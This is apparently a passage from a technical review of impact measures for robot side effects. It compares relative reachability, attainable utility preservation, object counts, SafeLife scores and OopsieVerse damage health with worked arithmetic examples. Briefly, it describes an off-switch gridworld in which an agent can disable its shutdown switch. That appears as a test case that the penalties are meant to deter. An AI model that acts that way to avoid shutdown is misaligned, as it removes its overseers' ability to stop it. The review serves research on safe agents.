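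Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility preservation when the designer supplies one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot collect the same reward twice in an episode. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects (2021)*, a review of this literature, describes attainable utility preservation as more general because it can measure impact through different value functions instead of just counting states.

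Designers can choose f separately from the rest of the measure. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination (2025)*, for example, uses the same difference between acting and doing nothing as AUP but averages only the negative changes. The choice of f can matter more than the choice between states and rewards. Turner and colleagues expect that RR would have passed all five of their gridworld tests, including the off-switch test, if it had used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

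### Why five random rewards were enough

AUP is meant to spare designers from listing every possible side effect, so it would be of little use if they had to find auxiliary rewards that covered them all. Turner and colleagues tested whether random rewards would work in five gridworlds, each with one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps.

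For each trial, the experimenters generated auxiliary rewards by assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-functions for these rewards over 6,000 episodes, moving randomly for the first 4,000. It earned 1 for completing the task. If it caused the side effect, the experimenters subtracted 2 from its performance score, but the agent did not observe this penalty. With 30 auxiliary rewards, the agent achieved the best outcome in four of the five gridworlds, failing only the off-switch test.

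Turner and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary rewards and found that five were enough. If the best achievable totals for different rewards were unrelated, they argue, a designer would expect to generate an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". That five were enough suggests that the totals rise and fall together. A crate in a corner rules out many states at once, and almost any random reward assigns a high value to some of them.

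This may not carry over fully to robots. In these gridworlds, the state is little more than the positions of the agent and one or two objects, so even a random reward depends on where the crate is. But a random reward computed from a robot's camera image might depend mostly on the lighting.

### The obstacles for a robot

The first obstacle to calculating RR is the number of states, because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. Six objects that can each stand in any of 100 places on a table have about 10^12 arrangements, which makes 10^24 pairs, not counting the positions of the robot's arm. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact RR is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

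Even in their gridworlds, they had to estimate reachability from the agent's experience. They started by treating all distinct states as unreachable from one another, then updated the estimates whenever the agent moved between states. With this method, a robot that has never opened the drawer has no record that it can be opened, so it registers no loss when the box blocks the drawer.

When positions are continuous, a robot will never return a glass to exactly the same point. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving partial credit for similar states. The agent gets credit of e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the state it reaches and the one it was aiming for. The credit is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, but someone has to choose how to measure δ. A glass 1 cm out of place earns credit of 0.37 if δ is in centimetres and 0.99 if it is in metres. This choice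 has much the same effect as the threshold τ in an object count and is just as easy to overlook.

Calculating either measure also requires knowing what would have happened after a no-op. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment for this. A physical robot can't both act and refrain from acting at the same time, so it would have to predict one of the two outcomes. This is less of a problem for benchmarks than for robots in homes, because an evaluator can restore a saved state in a simulator and let time pass without the robot acting.

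Comparing an action with a single no-op isn't always enough, either. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996, disabling the switch immediately gives a discounted total of 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it gives 249, so the penalty is only 1, even though doing nothing for both steps would have led to shutdown. This is why the agent that learned without a model failed that test. Turner and colleagues gave the successful version of AUP a perfect model, so it could simulate doing nothing for several steps in a row.

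AUP doesn't compare all pairs of states, but it needs a Q-function for each auxiliary reward. A VLA policy trained on demonstrations doesn't include these functions, so an evaluator would have to train them separately for that robot. They would also have to be accurate, because the five-step push above changes a total by at most 5 out of 250. An error of 2% of the maximum in either estimate could hide that change, unless the errors cancel. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli suggest that an agent could directly learn the difference between an action's Q-value and that of inaction, instead of learning two large numbers and subtracting them.

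### Attempts at larger environments

*SafeLife 1.0 (2019)* introduced a set of large, changing grid worlds for testing side effects, and stated that both RR and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to such environments. Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation each one requires.

The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues approximates RR. It rewards the agent for remaining able to reach a randomly chosen goal state after finishing its current task. If the goal is *n* steps from the current state and *n*′ steps from the baseline, the reward is the smaller of γ^*n* and γ^*n*′, so the agent gains nothing by making the goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. In an environment without randomness, the method gives the agent the same incentives as RR.

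To avoid a separate calculation for every goal, they trained one small neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates the state's value for reaching that goal. Instead of a perfect model, the agent used the no-op outcomes it had already experienced and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried a no-op. This worked about as well as an exact model in their gridworlds, and the assumption may be reasonable for a table where objects move only when the robot touches them.

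The table below gives the average number of side effects per episode. In the two Soko-coin puzzles, the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push into irrecoverable positions.

| Environment | No penalty | Exact method | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin, three boxes | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact method avoided every side effect until a third box was added, when the computer ran out of memory. The network ran in all three environments, but 22% of the side effects remained in the first, about 27% in the second and 35% in the third. The cluttered scenes of Li and colleagues contain 6 to 15 obstacles. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect the network's approximation to work well on a table that crowded.

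Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli scaled AUP to SafeLife, whose environments have billions of states, too many to give each one its own random reward. Their agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of its surroundings. They used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning a Q-function for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty. Each trial took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

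A single auxiliary reward was enough to reduce side effects, but Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli could not explain why it worked so well, or why using four or eight gave poor results although adding rewards had helped in the small gridworlds. When they replaced the compressed number with a random function of the image, it reduced side effects only slightly on three of the four tasks, so the choice of auxiliary reward seems to matter in a large environment. They also note that AUP had not been tested where the agent can't observe everything relevant, which is the normal situation for a robot with cameras.

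For such cases, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, speculates that a few rewards related to the agent's work might suffice. Designers could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and use the Q-functions it learned as its auxiliary set. The tasks in existing robot benchmarks could serve a similar purpose. An evaluator could start a second task where the first one ended and check whether the robot succeeds as often as it would have otherwise. This would take many extra episodes, and a clumsy robot's failures could hide the damage, but it would not require a map of every state.

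The weight λ is a separate problem. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of AUP: it needs an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary reward, it has no principled way of choosing λ to meet a safety target, and it offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. They replace the fixed λ with one that changes after every action:

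λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the loss from the latest action (between 0 and 1), α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions offset that increase. In the long run, the average loss settles at or below α, provided that a large enough λ would stop the harmful actions.

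The rule requires a way to detect a loss after each action. On a robot, this could be a check for whether any bystander object has just moved or broken. An object count would then set the weight of the impact penalty, but the robot would still need a way to calculate the penalty itself.

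## When a count of broken objects agrees with an impact measure

Nobody can calculate an exact impact measure for a cluttered kitchen, but the calculation for three simple objects takes a few lines, and the result can be compared with a count of broken objects. The model below is invented for this comparison, and its figures come from arithmetic, not published results.

### Three breakable objects

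A robot works near three objects. Each object has nine possible positions while intact and one permanent broken state, which makes ten states. The robot can move or break any of the objects, and nothing else changes them. The objects don't affect one another, and the model ignores the robot's own position, so the three objects together have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 states.

At the start all three objects are intact and the robot can reach all 1,000 states. When it breaks an object, that object has one state left instead of ten, so the number of reachable states falls to a tenth. With γ_r at 1, so that the number of steps doesn't matter, relative reachability (RR) is simply the share of states lost. After *m* breakages,

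RR = 1 − 10^(−*m*)

The result for attainable utility depends on the auxiliary rewards. One option is to use a separate reward for each object, which equals 1 at every step while that object is intact. Breaking an object cuts the robot's best achievable average for that reward from 1 to 0, so breaking *m* objects gives a mean loss of *m*/3 over the three rewards.

Another option is the kind of random reward that Turner and colleagues used, which assigns each of the 1,000 states a number between 0 and 1. Given a long enough horizon, the robot's best plan is to go to the highest-scoring state it can still reach and stay there. The largest of N independent random numbers between 0 and 1 is N/(N + 1) on average, so the robot can expect a score of 1000/1001 with everything intact and 100/101 after one breakage, with 100 states still reachable. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing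 the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this kind of expectation the *average optimal value* of a state, and the loss is the amount by which the breakage lowers it.

| Objects broken | Loss with one reward per object | RR | Expected loss with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.990 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.499 |

The penalty rises with each breakage in every column, so all three measures rank episodes in the same order as the count does. But the size of each increase depends on the measure. Under RR, the first breakage adds 90% of the largest possible penalty, while under random rewards the third adds 82%.

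The reason is that the measures average over different things. RR averages over goals that each specify the state of all three objects, and nine in ten of those goals require any given object to be intact. With a random reward, the robot needs to reach only one good state, and the best of 100 states is usually almost as good as the best of 1,000. RR therefore suits objects that are useful only together, such as the parts of one machine. Random rewards suit objects that can replace one another, such as spare glasses, and a count suits objects with separate uses.

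The contrast grows with the number of objects. With ten objects instead of three, the robot could break seven and still reach 1,000 states, for an expected loss of about 0.001 under random rewards. RR would be 0.9 after the first breakage, as before. The figure for random rewards depends on the long horizon, because a robot that gives most weight to the next few steps can't rely on rearranging the room to increase its reward. But when Turner and colleagues shortened the horizon in their gridworlds by lowering γ, the auxiliary values became sensitive to the agent's immediate surroundings, and the agent incurred a substantial penalty just for moving.

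### Why agreement on order isn't enough

Benchmarks compare averages over many episodes, and two measures that agree on every episode can still disagree on the average. For example, policy A might break one object in 30 of 100 episodes, while policy B breaks all three in 10 of 100.

| Policy | Total objects broken | Total RR | Total loss with random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27.0 | 0.27 |
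| B | 30 | 10.0 | 4.99 |

Policies A and B have the same count, but A scores nearly three times as bad as B under RR, and B scores almost twenty times as bad as A under random rewards.

To see where the disagreement comes from, write g(*m*) for any measure that depends only on the number of broken objects, with g(0) = 0. Its average over episodes is

E[g(*m*)] = Σ_k (g(*k*) − g(*k* − 1)) · P(*m* ≥ *k*)

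where P(*m* ≥ *k*) is the share of episodes in which the robot breaks at least *k* objects. Every such measure uses the same shares and differs only in how it weights them. If one policy has the higher share at every *k*, all increasing measures rank it as worse, and it makes no difference which one the evaluator picks. A and B fail this condition, since A more often breaks at least one object and B more often breaks at least two.

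An evaluator can check the condition without calculating any impact measure, by using an ordinary log to find the share of episodes with at least one broken object, at least two, and so on. Published scores rarely allow this check, because an average count gives only the sum of these shares and a collision flag gives only the share with at least one broken object. In this model the flag closely matches RR, which is already 0.9 after one breakage.

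### The count as a choice of auxiliary rewards

A count of broken objects is a value-difference measure, unlike a count of moved objects. If a robot breaks *m* of *n* objects and there is an auxiliary reward for keeping each one intact, the attainable-utility loss is *m*/*n*, which is the count on a different scale. A count of broken objects therefore measures attainable-utility loss for a hand-chosen set of rewards.

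The equivalence holds only if the damage is permanent. If the robot could repair an object in *k* steps, it could earn the reward from then on, and the loss would be 1 − γ^*k* instead of 1. With γ = 0.996 and *k* = 20, the loss is about 0.08, so counting the object as fully broken would overstate the loss by a factor of roughly twelve.

RR also contains a count, though less visibly. In the three-object model,

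−log₁₀(1 − RR) = *m*

If object *i* has *q*_i intact positions and this number varies between objects, the left-hand side becomes the sum of log₁₀(*q*_i + 1) over the broken objects. This is a weighted count, so an object with 99 intact positions counts twice as much as an object with nine. An evaluator who knew that the objects were independent could convert a count into RR without examining any states.

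The hand-picked set has narrower coverage. Turner and colleagues let the designer supply any finite set of auxiliary rewards and did not assume that the correct objective was among them. They hoped that preserving many unrelated abilities would also preserve the one people care about. The rewards behind a count cover only whether each listed object survives. Keeping every object intact therefore protects other goals only to the extent that they depend on nothing beyond the survival of those objects.

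### Objects that depend on one another

Suppose the three objects are a key and two medicine bottles in a cabinet that only this key opens. Some of each bottle's nine positions are inside the cabinet and some are on the table. With the key, the robot can reach all 1,000 states. If it drops the key down a drain, the key can't be recovered and the bottles stay where they are, which leaves one reachable state. RR is then 0.999, the same as if the robot had smashed everything. The count of broken objects is much too low. It is 0 because the key is undamaged, and it would be only 1 if an evaluator counted the lost key as broken.

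Rewards for keeping objects intact would also miss this loss, since both bottles are still whole. A reward for having a bottle on the table would detect it. Replacing a count with attainable utility doesn't help if the auxiliary rewards are the ones a count already implies.

Run R, in which a box slides in front of a drawer, is a milder case with no broken objects. If the robot can push the box aside in a few steps, almost nothing is lost and a count of 0 is nearly right. If the box is wedged against a wall and the gripper can't get behind it, the robot loses access to the drawer and everything in it, and the count is too low by as much as the drawer was worth. Turner gives a similar example in which an AI kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. The card is undamaged and has moved perhaps half a metre, but its owner can no longer pay with it.

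Dependence between objects can also make a count too high. Someone who wants to make tea needs both the teapot and its lid. Once the robot has broken the pot, breaking the lid as well leaves the tea drinker no worse off, but it raises the count from 1 to 2. Spare objects have the same effect. If a household has six identical glasses and never uses more than two at a time, only the fifth and sixth breakages reduce anyone's options.

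### Objects with different uses

A count gives every object a weight of 1, however useful it is. Suppose a workshop has ten jobs, of which eight need a press and one needs a paper cup. Breaking the press prevents 80% of the jobs, and breaking the cup prevents 10%. The count is 1 in both cases, which is too low for the press if the evaluator takes the cup as the standard, or too high for the cup if the press is the standard.

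RR doesn't necessarily do better. A press bolted to the floor has one intact position, while the cup might have nine. If the state includes only where things are and whether they work, breaking the press gives an RR of 0.5 and breaking the cup gives 0.9. RR puts the two in the right order only if the state also includes the things the press can make, because breaking the press then makes every state containing those products unreachable.

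Krakovna and colleagues recognise that people value access to some states much more than others. They suggest adding a weight for each state to the RR formula and learning the weights from human feedback. A count can also be weighted, and it needs far fewer weights because a dozen objects on a table can be in an enormous number of states. A household could probably rate a dozen objects in a few minutes. But it would have to rate them again whenever the objects changed, and general impact measures were meant to spare people from making such lists.

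### Changes that a pose log doesn't record

Much of what a robot can spoil never appears in a pose log, the record of each object's position and orientation. Turner and colleagues give the example of spilled paint, which interferes with the many goals that require a clean factory floor. If a robot tips over a paint can, the log shows one can turned by 90 degrees, whether the can was full or empty. The count of broken objects is 0 in both cases, which is right for the empty can but too low for the full one. Leaving a freezer door ajar or putting a cup of raw chicken juice back among the clean cups can also ruin someone's meal without breaking anything.

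A count of broken objects can also be too high when an evaluator uses a proxy for damage. For example, an evaluator who treats any fall from the table as a breakage will count a plastic cup that bounces the same as a glass that shatters.

An impact measure, like a count, can miss damage that the state description leaves out. RR calculated from the simulator's list of positions would show no loss from the paint, because states with and without paint on the floor would be identical. A more detailed state description would fix this and improve the count too.

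### Evidence from SafeLife

The closest thing to an empirical comparison comes from SafeLife, a set of grid worlds introduced in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife does not simulate robots. Its cells follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. The agent walks around the grid, adding or removing cells next to it. It earns reward for building patterns in blue areas or for removing red cells. It earns nothing from green cells, and the test is whether it leaves them alone.

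The side-effect score compares the level as the agent left it with a copy in which the agent never acted. Because some patterns keep changing, the evaluator runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and records how often each location holds a green cell. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two resulting maps, which is the least total effort needed to turn one into the other by moving, adding or removing cells. Moving a cell *x* squares counts as tanh(*x*/5) units of effort, and adding or removing one counts as 1.

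By this formula, a cell that ends up one square away adds about 0.20 to the score, a cell five squares away adds 0.76, and a cell that disappears adds 1. The score is a kind of object count in which a destroyed object counts as 1 and a moved object counts as a fraction. It doesn't measure what anyone can still reach or achieve. Unlike a pose log, it also doesn't track which cell is which, so swapping two green cells adds nothing to it.

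SafeLife can therefore test whether agents trained to preserve attainable utility also score well on something like a count. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained agents on four SafeLife tasks, with and without the penalty from attainable utility preservation (AUP). They also trained a "naive" agent penalized by roughly the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The table compares the results at the end of training.

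| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's reward against the unpenalised agent's | Naive agent against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
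| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced the count-like score on all four tasks, although nothing in its penalty refers to green cells. This is evidence that the two kinds of measure tend to change in the same direction. It is much less certain how closely they agree, because the reduction ranges from a quarter to almost three quarters across tasks and also varies within a single task. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, with newly generated levels, AUP's default settings left just over half of the side effects instead of 27.8%. The agents were also tested on the levels they had trained on.

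On the three tasks without random growth, the naive agent's penalty is nearly the same quantity as the side-effect score, which Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli offer as the reason it did so well on side effects. An agent trained on a count will tend to do best when side effects are also measured by a count, so this result doesn't show that a count captures impact better than AUP does. The naive agent's lower reward is more informative. It was penalized for every changed cell, whereas AUP gave only a small penalty for moving a crate that the agent could put back, and Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's higher reward to that freedom. The naive agent's collapse on the fourth task has more to do with its comparison state, since its penalty included cells that had changed without its involvement.

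What an agent learns from a count-like signal can carry over to other tasks. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe" agent only on SafeLife's step-by-step side-effect signal, then used it to steer other agents towards safer actions. Without further training, a safe agent trained on one task worked about as well on other tasks as one trained from scratch. They tested on 100 levels that the agents had not seen. They compared their method with agents penalised directly for side effects, but not with AUP.

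SafeLife covers only some of the ways in which a count can go wrong. Its cells depend on one another, since removing one can kill or create its neighbours, but all green cells are defined as equally important. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli state that a low side-effect score preserves the true objective "by construction", because they define the true objective to include the green patterns. Nobody in SafeLife needs a particular green cell for another task, as a person might need a particular object to open a drawer. The agent also adds and removes cells exactly, whereas a robot's arm might brush against something on the way.

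### Success on the next task

Testing what the robot can still do would be a more direct check on a count. Krakovna and colleagues based their future-task method on the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The environment isn't reset between tasks, so an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. This replaces the problem of defining a side effect with the easier one of defining which tasks might come next.

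Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli put the idea on a firmer footing. In their model, an agent starts work without knowing the true objective, and at each step a person has a fixed chance *p* of revealing it. They prove that, until then, the agent can do no better than to maximise a discounted total of

(1 − *p*) · (average reward of the current state) + *p* · (average optimal value of the current state)

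where both averages run over the objectives the person might have. The second term rewards the agent for staying able to do whatever comes next, and it weighs more when the next request is likely to come soon. They have not shown that AUP itself solves this problem, only that its penalty has a similar form.

They also ran a small version of the follow-up test in two gridworlds. An agent acted for ten steps, then received a new objective and pursued it as well as possible. Its score was the discounted total it earned under the new objective, including the first ten steps. They compared an AUP agent with an unpenalised one on 1,000 random objectives.

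| Gridworld | Side effect | Objectives on which AUP scored higher | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | 78% | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | 49% | 1.22 | −0.03 |

The mean advantage in the crate world was around 6% of the maximum possible score of about 250. In the other world, an agent that avoided the person scored almost the same on random objectives as one that didn't. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli say they are unsure why. One plausible explanation is that bumping into the person makes few states unreachable, so it doesn't lower the score on most random objectives. When the new objective explicitly penalised the side effect, AUP led by a wide margin in both worlds.

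They did not count objects, but the counts are easy to infer, and neither method does better in both of these small worlds. In the crate world, as in the Box environment, a count of moved objects would be 1 for either push, so it would miss the difference that the random objectives detected. In the other world, a count of people hit would separate the two agents perfectly, which the random objectives failed to do.

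A limited search of preprints found no robot study that compares object counts with RR, AUP or success on follow-up tasks, though one may exist elsewhere. Recent robot benchmarks cover parts of this comparison. *MANIGUARD* (2026) classifies both successes and failures as safe or unsafe, but only for the current task. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) measures how well a policy performs when experimenters change the scene before or during an instruction, for example by moving the target or inserting an obstacle, but those changes do not result from a robot's earlier mistakes.

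The missing test could run in a simulator. After each episode, the evaluator would save the final state and make a copy in which every bystander object is back where it would have been without the robot, while the task's own object stays where the robot put it. The same *K* follow-up tasks would then start from both states. If *p*_k is the success rate on task *k*, the loss caused by side effects is

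L = (1/*K*) · Σ_k (*p*_k(copy) − *p*_k(actual))

In the mug example, the follow-up tasks might be pouring water into the glass, fetching a spoon from the drawer and bringing the mug back. Suppose all three always succeed from the copy. L should then be about 0 for run P, where the glass slid 3 cm, and at least 1/3 for run Q, where it broke. For run R, L could be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, depending on how often the robot manages to shift the box.

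The same capable policy would have to carry out the follow-up tasks from both states, because a clumsy one would fail from both and hide the damage. This is a real risk, since in one set of stacking episodes that *MANIGUARD* classified, only 6 of 124 succeeded. It would also help to have people check which follow-up tasks are still possible, so that an impossible task isn't confused with a difficult one. *CALVIN-MAX* had reviewers check the tasks in 400 of its altered scenes, and they judged 398 feasible, none infeasible and two unclear.

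The number of runs is large but manageable. By the usual standards of statistical power, detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80% takes about 200 runs from each kind of state. Running five tasks from both states for each of a policy's 1,600 cluttered episodes in RoboPRO would take 16,000 runs.

The evaluator could then check whether episodes with higher counts have higher losses, and whether average count and average L rank the policies in the same order. The evaluator should compare only scenes with the same number of objects, because a crowded table raises the count for every policy. If the two rankings matched across several kinds of room, developers could keep using the count, which is easier to measure, to compare policies in similar rooms. If episodes with the same count had very different losses, the evaluator could use the failed follow-up tasks to identify which objects needed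 more weight.

The answer would still depend on the choice of follow-up tasks. Krakovna and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all possible goal states and left better choices, such as tasks learned from human preferences, to later work. For a domestic robot, it would make more sense to draw the tasks from the household's real requests. Even then, the impact measure would leave out a broken ornament that nobody ever asks the robot to touch, while a count of broken objects would include it.

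## Weighting irreversible damage above displacement

Suppose that over 100 episodes policy A moves 40 objects and breaks none, while policy B moves 5 objects and breaks another 2. Policy A has the worse count of moved objects and policy B has the worse count of broken ones. Ranking them on one scale requires an exchange rate *w*, the number of moved objects that count as much as one broken object:

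total = (objects moved but intact) + *w* · (objects broken)

The total is 40 for policy A and 5 + 2*w* for policy B, so B looks safer if *w* is below 17.5 and A looks safer if *w* is above it. An evaluator who counts every object out of place, broken or not, sets *w* to 1 and gets 40 for A and 7 for B. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) also imply values of *w*, although nobody chooses those values directly.

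### The rate implied by relative reachability

The smallest case that includes both kinds of change has one object with two positions and one permanent broken state. Like the earlier three-object model, this case and its figures are invented. The robot can move the object or break it in a single step. The reachability of each state, with discount factor γ, is as follows.

| State to reach | From the original position | From the other position | From the broken state |
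|---|---|---|---|
| Original position | 1 | γ | 0 |
| Other position | γ | 1 | 0 |
| Broken | γ | γ | 1 |

RR is the average loss compared with the original position. Moving the object makes only the original position harder to reach, so displacement costs (1 − γ)/3. Breaking it puts both positions out of reach, so breakage costs (1 + γ)/3. The exchange rate is therefore

*w* = (1 + γ) / (1 − γ)

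which is 19 when γ is 0.9 and 199 when γ is 0.99. At a rate of 19, policy B's total is 43, slightly worse than A's. At 199 it is 403, about ten times as bad. The discount factor alone makes this difference. When γ is 1, displacement costs nothing, so no number of moved objects adds up to a broken one. This agrees with a general result of Krakovna and colleagues, who point out that undiscounted RR penalises only irreversible changes.

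The rate also depends on how many positions the state description includes. If the object has nine positions, each one step from all the others, breaking it rules out nine states instead of two. The rate becomes (1 + 8γ)/(1 − γ), or 892 when γ is 0.99.

### A weight is a claim about repair time

Attainable utility gives a rate that is easier to interpret. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the object spends at its original place, putting it back is like the *k*-step repair considered earlier, and displacement costs

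(1 − γ^*k*) / (1 − γ)

One way to weight breakage against displacement is to compare how long each lasts. If a robot receives a penalty of 1 for every time step an object is out of place or broken, and later penalties are discounted by a factor γ per step, then a break that is never repaired has a total penalty of 1/(1 − γ). An object that is moved and then put back after *k* steps has a total penalty of (1 − γ^*k*)/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 and *k* at 10, the totals are 100 for breakage and about 9.6 for displacement. Dividing the first total by the second gives the weight of a broken object relative to a moved one, *w* = 1/(1 − γ^*k*), which is about 10.5 in this example.

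| Steps needed to put the object back | Loss from displacement (γ = 0.99) | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 1.6 |
| Never put back | 100 | 1 |

At this discount factor, an evaluator who sets *w* to 10 is therefore assuming that a typical displacement takes about ten steps to undo. Setting *w* to 1 means assuming that moved objects never return to their places.

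The length of a step also affects *w*. A ten-second push takes 10 steps if the robot acts once a second and 200 if it acts twenty times a second. With γ fixed at 0.99, *w* is 10.5 for the slower robot and 1.15 for the faster one. Keeping the discount rate per second the same would require raising γ to about 0.9995 for the faster robot.

Even a well-chosen rate can fail when many objects have moved, because a robot with one free hand has to put them back one at a time. If ten objects take ten steps each, the last one is out of place for 100 steps. Their losses total about 400, as much as four broken objects, but would total only 96 if each were the only one to put back. AUP would give 96, since it calculates each auxiliary reward as if the robot pursued nothing else. A person who wants the whole table back in order suffers a loss closer to 400.

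### Health scores in OopsieVerse

A benchmark can also grade damage by modelling its physical causes. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) does this with DamageSim, software that runs alongside two household simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Each tracked object starts with a health of 100, and at every step DamageSim subtracts any new mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. An object with a health of 0 is completely damaged. If an object has several rigid parts, such as a cabinet and its doors, each part has its own health, and the object's health is the lowest of these.

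For mechanical damage, it takes the contact forces on a part and splits each one into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component at right angles to it. Adding up the sizes of these components over all contacts gives F_∥ and F_⊥. A knock or a drop produces a large F_∥, while squeezing an object or pressing it against a wall produces a large F_⊥. The load and the damage in that step are

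load = α · F_∥ + β · F_⊥

damage = Λ · max(load − E, 0)

where α and β set how sensitive the part is to each kind of force, E is the load it can withstand, and Λ is the health it loses for each unit of load above E. Someone has to choose all four numbers for every object. The table gives some of the values that Balaji and colleagues used. The last column follows from the formula.

| Object | α | β | E | Λ | Load that removes all 100 points in one step |
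|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 16 |
| Vase | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Laptop | 1 | 0.5 | 80 | 100 | 81 |
| Microwave | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 200 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 | 300 |

The wineglass goes from undamaged to destroyed within one unit of load, so its health records little more than whether it broke. Eight of the 18 named entries, counting the robot, have a Λ of 100, and for these the health score behaves much like a count of broken objects. The microwave breaks more gradually, and a load of 110 takes ten steps to destroy it.

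The other two formulas have the same form. Thermal damage grows with the number of degrees outside a safe range, and fluid damage grows with the number of liquid particles touching a part beyond a tolerated number. A laptop tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each additional one, so 40 particles destroy it in one step. At 60 degrees, 10 above its limit, it loses only 1 point per step. DamageSim calculates these two kinds of damage only in OmniGibson, because RoboCasa doesn't provide the necessary readings.

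None of the formulas includes an object's position, so displacement adds no penalty, as in undiscounted RR. In one real-robot test, a policy trained only on demonstrations that caused no damage made room on a shelf by pushing a box of crackers instead of glass bottles. A count of moved objects could give both choices the same score.

### What GR00T damaged

Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, without further training on their tasks. *Safe completion* here means the robot finished the task without any recorded damage, and average health is the mean health over the episode.

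| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% | 71.25 |
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 33.55 |
| Pick up a scrubber | 28% | 8% | 85 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 50.73 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41.48 |
| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29.28 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2192 |

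On the microwave door, GR00T succeeds in 92% of episodes but succeeds without damage in only 4%. Balaji and colleagues report 30 episodes per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which would fit 25 episodes better. If so, 4% is a single episode. The stove's average health may also be given as a fraction of 1, unlike the other averages.

When GR00T moved an item from the counter to the microwave, all of its successes were safe, but mean health across all episodes was only 29.28. If health stayed at 100 in the successful episodes, it must have averaged about 12 in the failed ones. Safe completion doesn't distinguish harmless failures from destructive ones, and RoboPRO's hard success rate had the same weakness.

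These figures can include more than side effects, because DamageSim also tracks damage to the robot and can track damage to the task's own object, such as an egg the robot has to lift. For igniting wood, the damage that Balaji and colleagues anticipated was heat damage to the robot. A low rate of safe completion might therefore reflect an overheated gripper or a cracked egg, with no harm to anything else in the room.

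Another VLA policy, π0, completed 17.5% of its attempts on the four RoboCasa tasks, none of them safely. On the same tasks, GR00T averaged 73% completion and 18% safe completion.

Some evidence suggests that the damage signal is useful outside the simulator. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations recorded by people who couldn't see health scores, and another on a larger set after removing episodes where any object's health fell below 95. They ran each policy 20 times on a real robot, across two tasks. Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, occurred in 75% of runs with the first policy and 15% with the second. Task completion was similar, at 70% and 75%. The experiment supports using the score to select training data, but it didn't measure the loads at which real objects break, so it can't confirm the individual thresholds.

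Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas approximate the physics and that users must set the parameters by hand. They suggest that language models could supply many of the values. More accurate values would still leave several questions about weighting open:

- Health never recovers. A robot part that overheats briefly stays damaged after it cools, and a wet laptop gets no credit for drying out.
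- An object's health is that of its worst part, so once one cabinet door is at 0, breaking the other adds nothing.
- Every object has the same 100 points. A destroyed wineglass and a destroyed laptop lower the average equally.

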